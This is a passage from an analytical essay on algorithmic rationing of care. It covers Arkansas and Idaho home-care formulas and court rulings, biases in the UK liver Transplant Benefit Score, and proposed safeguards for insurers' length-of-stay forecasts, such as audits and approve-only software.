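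A nurse who knew the patient would probably have noticed either kind of error. But people who lost hours because of the coding mistake could not find it, because they saw only their new totals.

The courts ruled on the narrower question of whether the state had given the public proper notice of the change. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule with adequate public notice. The state kept using it under an emergency rule, and Griffen held the agency in contempt for "willful defiance." The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2, holding that the emergency rule complied with his order.

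A state can comply with a ruling about notice and still adopt another bad formula. Arkansas replaced its system after 2018. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the first algorithm, the new system classified 30% of the people in the program as ineligible for any care. Many of them lost care before they could appeal, although the advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Some of those people may have been ineligible, but they should still have had a hearing before their attendants stopped coming.

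### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget instead of weekly hours. An assessor filled in an inventory of each person's needs, and a formula converted the answers into dollars. According to the legal research service Midpage (2015), the services in a person's plan could not exceed that budget unless the person appealed. In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but didn't explain why it was lower.

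The formula came from a regression, a standard method for predicting one quantity from several others. It has the form:

budget = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is an answer from the inventory, such as how much help the person needs to eat. Each *b* is a weight, which a statistician chooses so that the results come as close as possible to what the state spent on people in the past. The constant, *b*₀, is the same for everyone, and including it makes the errors add up to zero across the records used to fit the formula. This helps the state plan, because it can estimate its total bill even if the formula is wrong about every individual.

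Prediction errors stop canceling out when each person's spending is capped at the predicted amount, as happened when stays were capped at the average length. People who need less than their budget leave the rest unspent, while people who need more don't get the additional care.

An official can also reduce the constant, which lowers everyone's limit without reassessing anyone. Idaho changed its constant, weights and choice of variables in 2011. A regression can show how past spending varied with people's answers but not whether that spending was enough.

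Participants and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012. Their complaint describes cuts of up to 42% (ACLU of Idaho, 2019). The state had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. It also argued that calculating a smaller budget didn't entitle anyone to a hearing, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). Some Medicare Advantage plans made a similar argument, that ending coverage during a stay wasn't a formal coverage decision. The federal appeals court rejected Idaho's argument and left in place an order that restored the earlier level of services.

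Once the formula was public, the plaintiffs' experts could test it. Richard Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, later said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, and had fitted the formula to the rest. He also said the state's own tests had found differences between regions that nobody could explain.

In March 2016, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Judge Lynn Winmill wrote that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). The ruling went further than those in Arkansas because it covered the quality of the formula as well as the notice.

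The two sides settled later that year, and Idaho agreed to develop a new system with participants and their families. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state still hasn't put a fair system in place, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with both sides, to speed things up. The ACLU represents the participants, so "fair" is its own judgment, but the appointment suggests the settlement wasn't going well.

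### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

UK surgeons transplanted 874 livers from deceased donors in 2024/25, according to NICE's *New machines that keep donor livers alive outside the body*. When a liver becomes available, several patients could usually use it and all but one will have to keep waiting, so somebody has to rank them.

Until 2018 each transplant center had first claim on most livers from its own area and gave priority to its sickest patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, then introduced a national list and the Transplant Benefit Score. The score applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the most urgent patients come first, followed by several smaller groups, including some children. The score ranks most of the remaining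 adults, using 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. A surgeon can decline an offered liver, which then goes to the next patient.

For each patient, the software makes two predictions, one with this liver and one without a transplant. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) gives the calculation, which has this form:

score = Σ *S*with(*t*) − Σ *S*without(*t*)

*S*(*t*) is the predicted chance that the patient is still alive on day *t*. The sum of these chances over five years is the number of days the patient can expect to live in that period, at most about 1,825. The score is the difference between the two sums, in days.

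The chances come from Cox models, a common tool in survival research. Each model starts with a survival curve for a typical patient and raises it to a power that depends on the patient's details:

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^exp(β · (*x* − μ))

Here *x* stands for the patient's details, μ for the average values and β for the weights. If a typical patient has an 80% chance of surviving to a given day and this patient's power is 2, this patient's chance is 0.8², or 64%. There are four models, two for patients with liver cancer and two for those without.

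Survival is a poor guide to priority for some patients, such as those with severe itching from a liver disease that isn't about to kill them. The policy sets aside 10% of the livers that reach this stage for a group of such conditions, called variant syndromes, and ranks those patients mainly by waiting time. The 10% roughly matches their share of the waiting list. Software picks the livers at random. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* found that 491 of 4,910 livers, exactly 10%, had gone to this group. People could argue for a different share, but because the number is public, anyone can check whether the software follows it.

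### Why younger patients score lower

The agency says on its page about the *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants. A score that counts only the first five years can't measure that. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 33 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and 13 with. The younger patient would gain 30 years and the older one 12. Within the first five years, though, the younger would gain two and the older four, so the older patient gets the liver.

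Modeling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh shows how large the difference is. The two age groups had the same median score on the UK's older measure of liver disease severity.

| Median prediction | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant, out of five years | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

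Predicted survival after a transplant, shown in the second row, barely differs between the groups. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's prediction is close to the maximum. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, even though the scheme was promoted mainly for also considering what happens afterward.

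The gap in the first row is harder to judge. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, and a scheme meant to prevent deaths should take that into account. But the waiting-list records are censored, because nobody can observe how long a patient who got a transplant would have lived without it. The patients who got transplants quickly were also often the sickest. The 263 and 861 days are therefore estimates based on incomplete data.

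Narayanan and colleagues report that the designers chose five years because they had good data for only that long. A patient group had objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would undercount the benefit to young adults. But predicting survival over 20 years would mean relying on operations from decades ago, and it might leave a 65-year-old with little chance against a 30-year-old. Some people would call that fair because the younger patient has had less life, while others would call it age discrimination. Better data can't settle this disagreement, and the designers should not have settled it by using whichever follow-up period was convenient.

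Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to a second fault in the score in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet*. Other things equal, the models predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients who didn't have cancer. Cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the designers had fitted the cancer and non-cancer models to different groups of patients, so each model could look sensible until someone ran the same patient through both.

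### The official reply

The *Financial Times* reported on the age problem in November 2023, quoting Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that a patient under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, "no matter how ill." NHS Blood and Transplant told Narayanan and colleagues that it was wrong to say that nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received livers by other routes.

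These figures disprove the claim that young patients had no chance, but they don't show that the chance was fair. They leave out how many young people were waiting, how ill they were and how many died. Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to an NHS figure that TechInformed cites from a BBC report. That difference doesn't prove the scheme was unfair, because patients who can survive a wait will wait longer when the most urgent patients go first.

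The agency's stronger defense is that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported this drop, and also found that survival after transplants didn't worsen and that death rates became more equal across age groups. Some of the authors work for the agency, though their data come from a national registry.

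The improvement is less clear in later years. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied by year from 6% to 12%, according to the ninety-month review, and the pandemic affected some of those years. Because the national list and the score were introduced together, neither comparison can isolate the score's effect. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing livers nationally may explain part of the early gain.

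### Slow corrections

The agency has revised the score, but slowly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper for the agency's advisory group, describes "unexpected results" when statisticians tried to update the models, which they traced partly to the registration year they used as a baseline. The agency updated the models in October 2022, partly to correct the disadvantage to cancer patients. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in the hospital, but it kept the five-year limit.

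A formal review followed in 2025. Its draft recommended a simpler score based on need that would not use age as an unadjusted variable, a public calculator, and a way for patients to appeal their priority. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed these changes. But it pointed out that earlier changes agreed by the advisers had gone more than five years without being put into practice. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups had asked the reviewers to give more weight to life-years beyond the cap.

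A score based on need would settle the argument over the cap because it would no longer measure benefit. Losing that measure may matter less than it sounds, since the current score hardly distinguishes between patients' prospects after surgery. But more livers could go to patients who are very sick and unlikely to do well.

In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* paper that exposed the cancer problem. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score.

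### What changes when the supply is fixed

Arkansas keeps the money when it cuts an attendant's hours, as Ruth's insurer does when it ends her coverage, but NHS Blood and Transplant saves nothing when it passes over a 30-year-old for a liver. The worry that insurers refuse care to keep the savings therefore applies to home care but hardly at all to liver allocation. The UK's liver score still put some patients at a disadvantage for years, so removing the financial incentive isn't enough to make a formula fair.

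A home-care budget can also grow, unlike the supply of donor livers. The Idaho court restored services for a whole group of people, and no other participant lost an attendant as a direct result. Legislatures can spend only so much, but Idaho had determined that these people cost less to support at home than in an institution, so a cut that forced someone into an institution could cost the state more. A judge who moved every young patient up the liver list would move older patients down it, and those patients wouldn't be in court to object.

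The usual protections for insured patients depend on this difference. An insurer can keep paying for Ruth's nursing care while she appeals, or let software approve requests but allow only a doctor to refuse them. Neither protection works for a donor liver, because it won't keep while a patient appeals, and offering it to one patient means refusing it to the others. It can be reasonable to use a forecast to decide who waits for a liver, provided the people who run the scheme choose the priority rule openly and correct it when it goes wrong. The UK did fairly well at choosing its rule openly, though it never properly defended the five-year limit, but it did poorly at correcting the rule.

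Other lessons from managed care hold in both settings. The choice of what to predict matters at least as much as the accuracy of the prediction. Idaho predicted past spending and the UK predicted survival over five years, but neither was what the program was supposed to provide. Records of past care are a weak guide to need because they reflect earlier decisions about who got what care. A good average result can also hide poor results for one group, as it did for young adults on the liver list.

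Outsiders also need to be able to check the formula. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Officials told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand it. But a surgeon had built a web version of the calculator, and she could see the problem by trying different ages in it. People in Idaho needed a court order to see their formula, and the families suing UnitedHealth still don't have nH Predict's code.

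Even the supply of livers isn't completely fixed. The ninety-month review found that the agency offered 2,006 livers to all centers at once after everyone in the normal sequence had declined them, and that surgeons transplanted 777. NICE has recommended machines that keep livers working outside the body, which give surgeons more time to test doubtful ones. Transplanting more of the donated livers wouldn't help the patient who is second in line tonight, but unlike a better ranking, it could shorten the list next year.

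## Safeguards that keep a forecast from becoming a quota

An insurer can usually pay for a few more days of nursing care while someone checks a decision, so it has time to catch many mistakes before they harm anyone. The table lists safeguards roughly in the order they would apply to a case, from the software's first output to the published statistics. Insurers or governments have tried some of them, though rarely in a way that would show how well they work.

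| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A range instead of one date, used only to schedule a review | Care that ends by default on the predicted day | Review dates tried since the 1970s; ranges proposed |
| Software may approve but not deny | Automated refusals | Tried |
| No staff goals or vendor pay tied to denials or to the forecast | Reviewers who gain from refusing | Partly tried |
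| Payment continues until an independent decision | Patients who can't afford to wait for an appeal | Tried in Medicaid |
| Random audits of denials nobody appealed | Mistakes nobody challenges | Tried occasionally; routine audits proposed |
| Random exemptions from the limit | Records that hide what patients needed | Proposed |
| Published rates, with an audit when they jump | Changes that outsiders notice years later | Some publication tried; automatic audits proposed |
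| An open budget and priority rule | Rationing disguised as a medical judgment | Tried for organs and vaccines |

### A range and a review date

Suppose the software gives Ruth's reviewer a single number, 17 days. In the invented group of hip patients, half need between 9 and 21 days. A better report would give that range and list the facts that might put Ruth near the top of it, such as the stairs at home. The reviewer would then have no single day to treat as the end of her stay.

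Humpherys and Jones want medical AI to report all of its probabilities, or at least the total probability of the diagnoses it leaves out. In their chest-pain example, an insurer covers a scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. Suppose the software lists only the two harmless diagnoses but reports a 30% chance that the patient has an unlisted one, and the unlisted diagnoses carry risks of 10% to 50%. The insurer can then calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, which is high enough to approve the scan.

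These examples are hypothetical, and Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that researchers do not yet know whether clinicians decide better when they see probabilities. Reviewers can also turn a range into a limit. If they treated day 21 as the last acceptable day, a quarter of the hip patients would still lose care they needed.

Restricting what the forecast is used for is therefore more important. It should set the date when someone reviews Ruth's case, as the PSROs' norms were meant to do, and have no part in the decision. A review on day 14 would include half of the group, while waiting until day 21 would reduce that to a quarter but let more unnecessary days pass first.

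Medicare's guidance lets plans predict how long a patient will stay, but not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations complained that the guidance doesn't explain how a company should keep the prediction from influencing the reviewer. Reviewers for at least one insurer could see in the claim file what predictive tools had contributed.

An insurer could show the forecast to the staff who schedule reviews and hide it from the reviewers who decide coverage. The reviewers would lose some information, but little that is relevant to their decision. Coverage depends on whether Ruth still needs daily skilled care, which can't be determined from how long other people stayed.

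### Software that can only approve

Several states already bar software from denying care by itself. Mello and colleagues would go further and make insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the rest without an AI-written case summary that recommends denial. Mello and colleagues accept that this would save less time.

All three companies in the Senate inquiry said their automation could approve requests but not deny them. The subcommittee's staff thought this might be technically true but still leave reviewers under pressure to follow the software. Reviewers see only the requests that weren't automatically approved, and they may take that as a reason to deny them. One CVS program included a suggestion that the company focus on cases with "a significant probability to be denied."

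Suppose 880 of 1,000 requests deserve approval and the software approves 700 of those. Of the 300 left for the reviewers, 180 deserve approval, or 60%. Reviewers who used to see mostly good requests now see a much higher share of bad ones, and they may become too suspicious of the good ones that remain.

The insurer could check for this by mixing 100 of the approved requests into the reviewers' pile without marking them. Those patients would get their care immediately, whatever the reviewers decided. If the reviewers refused 15 of the 100, either they were too strict or the software was too generous, and an outside physician could read the 15 charts to find out which. This would add a third to the reviewers' workload. No insurer appears to have published such a test.

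### Who gains from a refusal

Hiding the forecast from reviewers does little good if their managers score them against it. The remedy is to drop any goal for keeping patients' stays close to the forecast and to stop paying contractors a share of the savings.

The main accreditor of US health plans already expects each plan to tell its members that it doesn't reward staff for denials. But naviHealth's goal rewarded case managers for matching a forecast, which isn't formally a reward for denials. A useful ban on such incentives would have to cover any measure that improves when a patient leaves sooner, including average length of stay.

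Targets can also come from a company's budget. In April 2021, CVS began using AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities and expected to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. Once executives count on savings that large, staff may feel pressure to deliver them even without personal quotas.

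An insurer could instead pay a contractor a flat fee per review, adjusted for wrong approvals and wrong denials found in a random sample of both. With a flat fee, though, the contractor earns more per hour by rushing. The insurer would also still save money on every refusal, and it could replace a contractor that approved too much. No study compares ways of paying reviewers, so the case for flat fees rests mostly on the incentives and on what happened at naviHealth.

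### Payment until an independent decision

If Ruth loses a fast appeal, she must pay for the days she spent waiting, so a patient with no savings may go home without appealing. The plan could instead keep paying until the independent reviewer decides, regardless of who wins.

Medicaid has long had a version of this rule. A recipient who appeals a cut before it takes effect can generally keep the service until the hearing, although the state can sometimes seek repayment if the recipient loses. The advocates say this protection failed in Arkansas's second home-care system.

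The cost depends mostly on how quickly the reviewer works. Suppose a plan ends 1,000 nursing stays at $500 a day, every patient appeals, and decisions take two days. About half of the patients lose, which is close to the actual rate in fast appeals (the other figures here are invented). The plan pays $500,000 for 1,000 days it didn't owe. If the patients who lose would otherwise have stayed another ten days each, the plan still saves $2 million by ending their coverage. If decisions took ten days, it would save nothing.

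The rule is harder to apply when a plan refuses to admit someone, because there is no care to continue. The nearest equivalent would be for the plan to pay for the first week in the nursing facility during the dispute. At traditional Medicare's average of about $16,000 a stay, a week for a patient who turned out not to qualify might cost a plan a few thousand dollars. Patients would wait in the right place, but a plan that won the dispute would have to move someone who had just settled in.

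### Auditing the denials nobody appealed

Even generous appeal rights don't help patients who are denied care and don't appeal. An insurer or regulator can estimate how many of these patients should have received care by having independent physicians read a random sample of their charts.

Suppose an insurer receives 50,000 requests for nursing-facility admission in a year and matches the averages that the inspector general's office, OIG, found for June 2024. It denies 6,000 of them. Patients appeal 1,080 denials and win 1,026, which leaves 4,920 that nobody has tested. The number of charts to sample, *n*, depends on how precise the answer has to be:

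*n* = *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence, *p* is the share of wrongful denials the auditors expect, and *d* is the margin of error they will accept. They don't know *p* yet, so they use 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points, they need 385 charts, which they might round up to 400.

Suppose the physicians judge that 80 of the 400 denials were wrongful, or 20%. The confidence interval is:

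0.20 ± 1.96 · √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.20 ± 0.039

The wrongful share is therefore between about 16% and 24%, so between 790 and 1,180 of the 4,920 patients should have been admitted. If every denial reversed on appeal was also wrongful, between 30% and 37% of all 6,000 denials were wrongful. From the appeals alone, an outsider could say only that this share was between 17% and 99%.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the physicians' mistakes. Suppose only 50 of the 400 denials were wrongful. If the physicians caught 45 of those and judged 35 of the 350 sound denials wrongful, they would report the same 80. The true share would be 12.5%, well outside the interval. Two physicians should therefore judge each chart separately, without knowing what the insurer decided, and a third should settle disagreements. The sample should include some approved requests, because physicians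 who know they are reading only denials can guess the decision.

At a hypothetical price of $300 per chart, the audit would cost $120,000, less than the cost of eight average nursing stays. Precise estimates for smaller groups would cost more because auditors would have to review more charts. If the sample included 40 nursing-home residents, whom insurers refuse unusually often, the margin of error for that group would be about 12 percentage points. Comparing contractors would require several hundred charts from each, and halving the margin of error would require four times as many.

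The auditors should also be able to get records missing from the original request, since AHIP blames some denials on administrative causes such as missing records. Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* lists AHIP's other examples, including out-of-network providers and services the plan excludes. The audit could count denials for those reasons separately from denials of patients who qualified for care but lacked a document.

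The inspector general's earlier random sample of denials shows that such audits are feasible. In 2024, CMS also began focused audits in which physicians read some denied requests. It expected that year's audits to cover plans with about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. The Senate subcommittee found it unclear how many charts the physicians would read, and worried that they would detect too few wrongful denials to deter insurers.

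Audits have a poor record of deterring improper denials. In 2015 CMS audited insurer contracts and cited 56% of them for clinically inappropriate denials, but the problem persisted. An audit that finishes a year later is also too late to help the patients in its sample, while one that finished within a week could still get some of them into a nursing facility.

### Letting a few patients stay

An insurer could exempt a random sample of patients from any attempt to end their stays by the forecast date. Their records would show how long patients stay when nobody cuts their coverage short, which an audit of denials can't show. The records would also be free of the censoring that makes later forecasts too low, so the insurer could use them to retrain the software or at least to check it.

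In the invented hip group, a cap at 16.6 days shortens stays by an average of 3.8 days per patient. Exempting 5% of 1,000 patients would restore 190 days, which adds about 1.5% to the days the insurer pays for. But stays vary so widely that an average based on those 50 patients could be off by about three days. Estimating the average to within a day takes roughly 430 exempt patients, so a small plan would have to pool its records with others or wait several years.

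Nobody in the sample gets less care than before, but the exemption is awkward for the insurer to explain. If the insurer thinks the limit is harmless, exempting patients costs it money for no benefit, and if it thinks the limit is harmful, it should not impose it on everyone else. The exemption makes most sense when the insurer doesn't know whether the limit does harm.

Exempt patients might also stay longer than they needed, so someone independent would have to record how each one recovered. In 1989, the Institute of Medicine called more broadly for more research on how utilization management affected patients as well as purchasers' costs.

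### Published rates and automatic audits

The Senate subcommittee recommended that CMS collect denial data for each type of service and audit insurers whose rates jump. CMS needs the breakdown because an overall rate can hide a jump in one service, as UnitedHealthcare's did when its denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021. If an increase of a third in one year had triggered an audit, CMS would have reviewed the company's 2021 decisions.

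The same rule would have missed the other two insurers. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by about 24% in 2021 and again in 2022, just too little to trigger an audit. CVS refused nearly a fifth of nursing-facility requests every year, so its rate never jumped. A regulator would also need a trigger for rates that are high but steady. In the inspector general's data, insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, so auditors could start with the insurers at the top of that range.

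For decisions to end a stay, the most useful number might be how often coverage ends close to the forecast date. If the patients in the invented group left when they were ready, only about 8% of stays would end within a day of the forecast, or about 16% with the sharper forecast. If 40% of an insurer's stays ended that close to the forecast, it would almost certainly be working as a limit. Insurers could publish this figure, and how often staff extend a stay past the predicted date, without revealing anything about their software.

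CMS has changed its position on service-level data more than once. When it wrote earlier reporting rules, it declined to require the data, saying that so much information "could be overwhelming." KFF replied that policymakers could use it even if patients couldn't. In August 2024 CMS proposed to collect the data. But in June 2026 HHS OIG was still recommending that CMS collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one. An update on that recommendation is due on December 7, 2026.

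The inspector general also asked CMS to fix whatever was going wrong in insurers' initial reviews and to find out why nursing-home residents fared so much worse. CMS didn't commit to any of this.

Each year, plans have also had to publish a comparison of prior authorization's effects on members with disabilities or low incomes and its effects on everyone else. The comparison covers all services together, and APTA (2025) reports a proposal to break it down by individual service. In November 2025, however, CMS proposed rolling back health-equity requirements for the committees that oversee utilization management (Gaynor, *CMS Releases CY27 MA, Part D Policy and Technical Changes Proposed Rule*).

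Some states have been more willing to require publication. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes state laws that make insurers report their patterns of approval and denial.

In response to the 2026 findings, Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which supports Medicare Advantage, pointed out that the data came from 2024 and that plans had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, cited the inspector general's earlier estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for unnecessary care. A CVS spokesperson told Becker's that the company reviews requests promptly and has a clear appeals process.

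The industry's cuts in prior authorization are welcome, but they would complicate an automatic audit. Suppose an insurer denies 120 of 1,000 requests, then stops requiring approval for services that accounted for 200 of those requests, all of which it approved. It still denies 120, but its denial rate rises from 12% to 15%. Insurers should therefore publish the numbers of requests and denials as well as the rate, so that nobody mistakes a reduction in paperwork for stricter review.

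Published rates show little about why an insurer refused someone, so the Institute of Medicine also wanted review companies to open their criteria to outside scrutiny. The companies worried that competitors would copy the criteria and that doctors would learn to game them. The Institute's committee found both concerns reasonable but thought openness mattered more. But it urged regulators to be cautious, because premature rules could lock in bad methods or push employers toward blunter ways of cutting costs. That advice made sense when private review was new and insurers rarely refused care outright, but neither is true today.

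Mello and colleagues want regulators to make insurers disclose which AI tools they used, how they used them and what the results were. They also recommend that companies vet tools before adopting them, monitor them for bias and invented facts, and train the staff who use them. CMS had already turned down a similar request, saying the benefit didn't justify the extra work for insurers. The work could be considerable, since one large insurer reported a thousand uses of AI, but a company with too many tools to list is unlikely to be supervising them properly.

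### Stating the budget

All of these safeguards assume that the insurer can pay for everyone who qualifies. Medicare Advantage plans have to pay, because they must cover what traditional Medicare covers. A plan that ends Ruth's stay to meet a savings goal is therefore applying a limit that isn't in her contract. But a state home-care program may not have enough money for everyone who qualifies, in which case some of them have to go without care.

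The Institute of Medicine distinguished plan-wide limits, such as 30 days of inpatient psychiatric care, from decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. It saw no evidence in 1989 that reviewers were rationing necessary care patient by patient, but it thought prior review could become a tool for doing so. A plan-wide limit is cruder, but members can read it before they join and employers can argue about it.

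Suppose a state's assessors find that people in its home-care program need 12,000 hours of help a week, but the legislature has funded only 10,000. The state could cut everyone's hours by a sixth, so that a person assessed as needing 36 hours would receive 30, or it could fund help with eating and turning over in bed first and housework last. Either way, the state should list the assessed need and the funded hours separately in each person's notice.

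If the state instead lowers the assessment to 30, the shortage disappears from its records. The person can't tell whether an assessor misjudged her disability or the money ran out, though she would need to complain to different people in each case. Next year's formula would also start from 30.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States as a good example of open priorities. Officials named broad groups, such as health workers and older people, when they could have ranked individuals by predicted risk of death. The reasons they gave included gratitude as well as risk. People could work out roughly when their turn would come and object if they thought the order was wrong.

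Broad groups have drawbacks too. Some people in a priority group face less danger than others outside it, and well-organized groups may lobby for higher priority. An open rule doesn't prevent this, but it lets everyone see who has been moved up. Legislators may dislike this visibility because they would have to defend a shortage that a formula could have hidden.

### The case against predicting individuals

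Wang and colleagues have a deeper objection to systems like nH Predict. They use the term predictive optimization for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer and the organization using it can show otherwise. The argument applies fully to nH Predict only if its forecasts decide coverage, which UnitedHealth denies.

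"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and examined eight closely, checking each for seven flaws. An accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision, or the system may predict the wrong thing. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system judges, and some outcomes are hard to predict with any data. The system may work worse for some groups, people may game it, and a fair appeals process may use up the time the system was supposed to save.

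One of the eight was ImpactPro, a product of naviHealth's owner, Optum. It was supposed to identify patients whose serious health needs called for extra help, but it predicted their costs instead. Costs are a poor guide to need because trouble getting care also lowers them. An insurer makes a similar mistake when it trains software on nursing stays that were cut short.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that critics shouldn't have to keep proving harm, and they offer 27 questions that developers should be able to answer before anyone uses their system. But they chose the eight systems for their importance, so the eight may not be typical of the 47. Some of the evidence comes from related systems or the researchers' own analysis.

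A bigger gap in Wang and colleagues' argument is that they mainly compare the systems with what developers promised. A system can fall well short of those promises and still do better than the people it replaced, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased. Banning forecasts would not fix the uneven hours that Arkansas's nurses set or the rise in refusals after Humana's training sessions.

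They reply that there are other options besides prediction and unaided discretion. For many tasks, a simple formula worked out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning, and the person it affects can check it. Where nobody can predict well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery could suit research grants or college places, but it would be a strange way to decide who stays in a nursing home when a therapist can examine each patient.

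Wang and colleagues also question whether prediction is enough for a good decision. An earlier paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem like this. Ending Ruth's coverage isn't like this either, because it changes the length of the stay that the software was predicting. The four later joined a larger group, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in a working paper on moving from prediction to intervention.

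The objection isn't equally strong for livers and nursing care. A transplant service has to predict how long each patient would live with a particular liver, because it can't find out until after it has given the liver to someone. Ruth's reviewer has an easier question, because a nurse or therapist can check at her bedside on day 17 whether she needs skilled care that day. A forecast can help the nursing home plan for her discharge, but the insurer doesn't need one to decide whether to keep paying.
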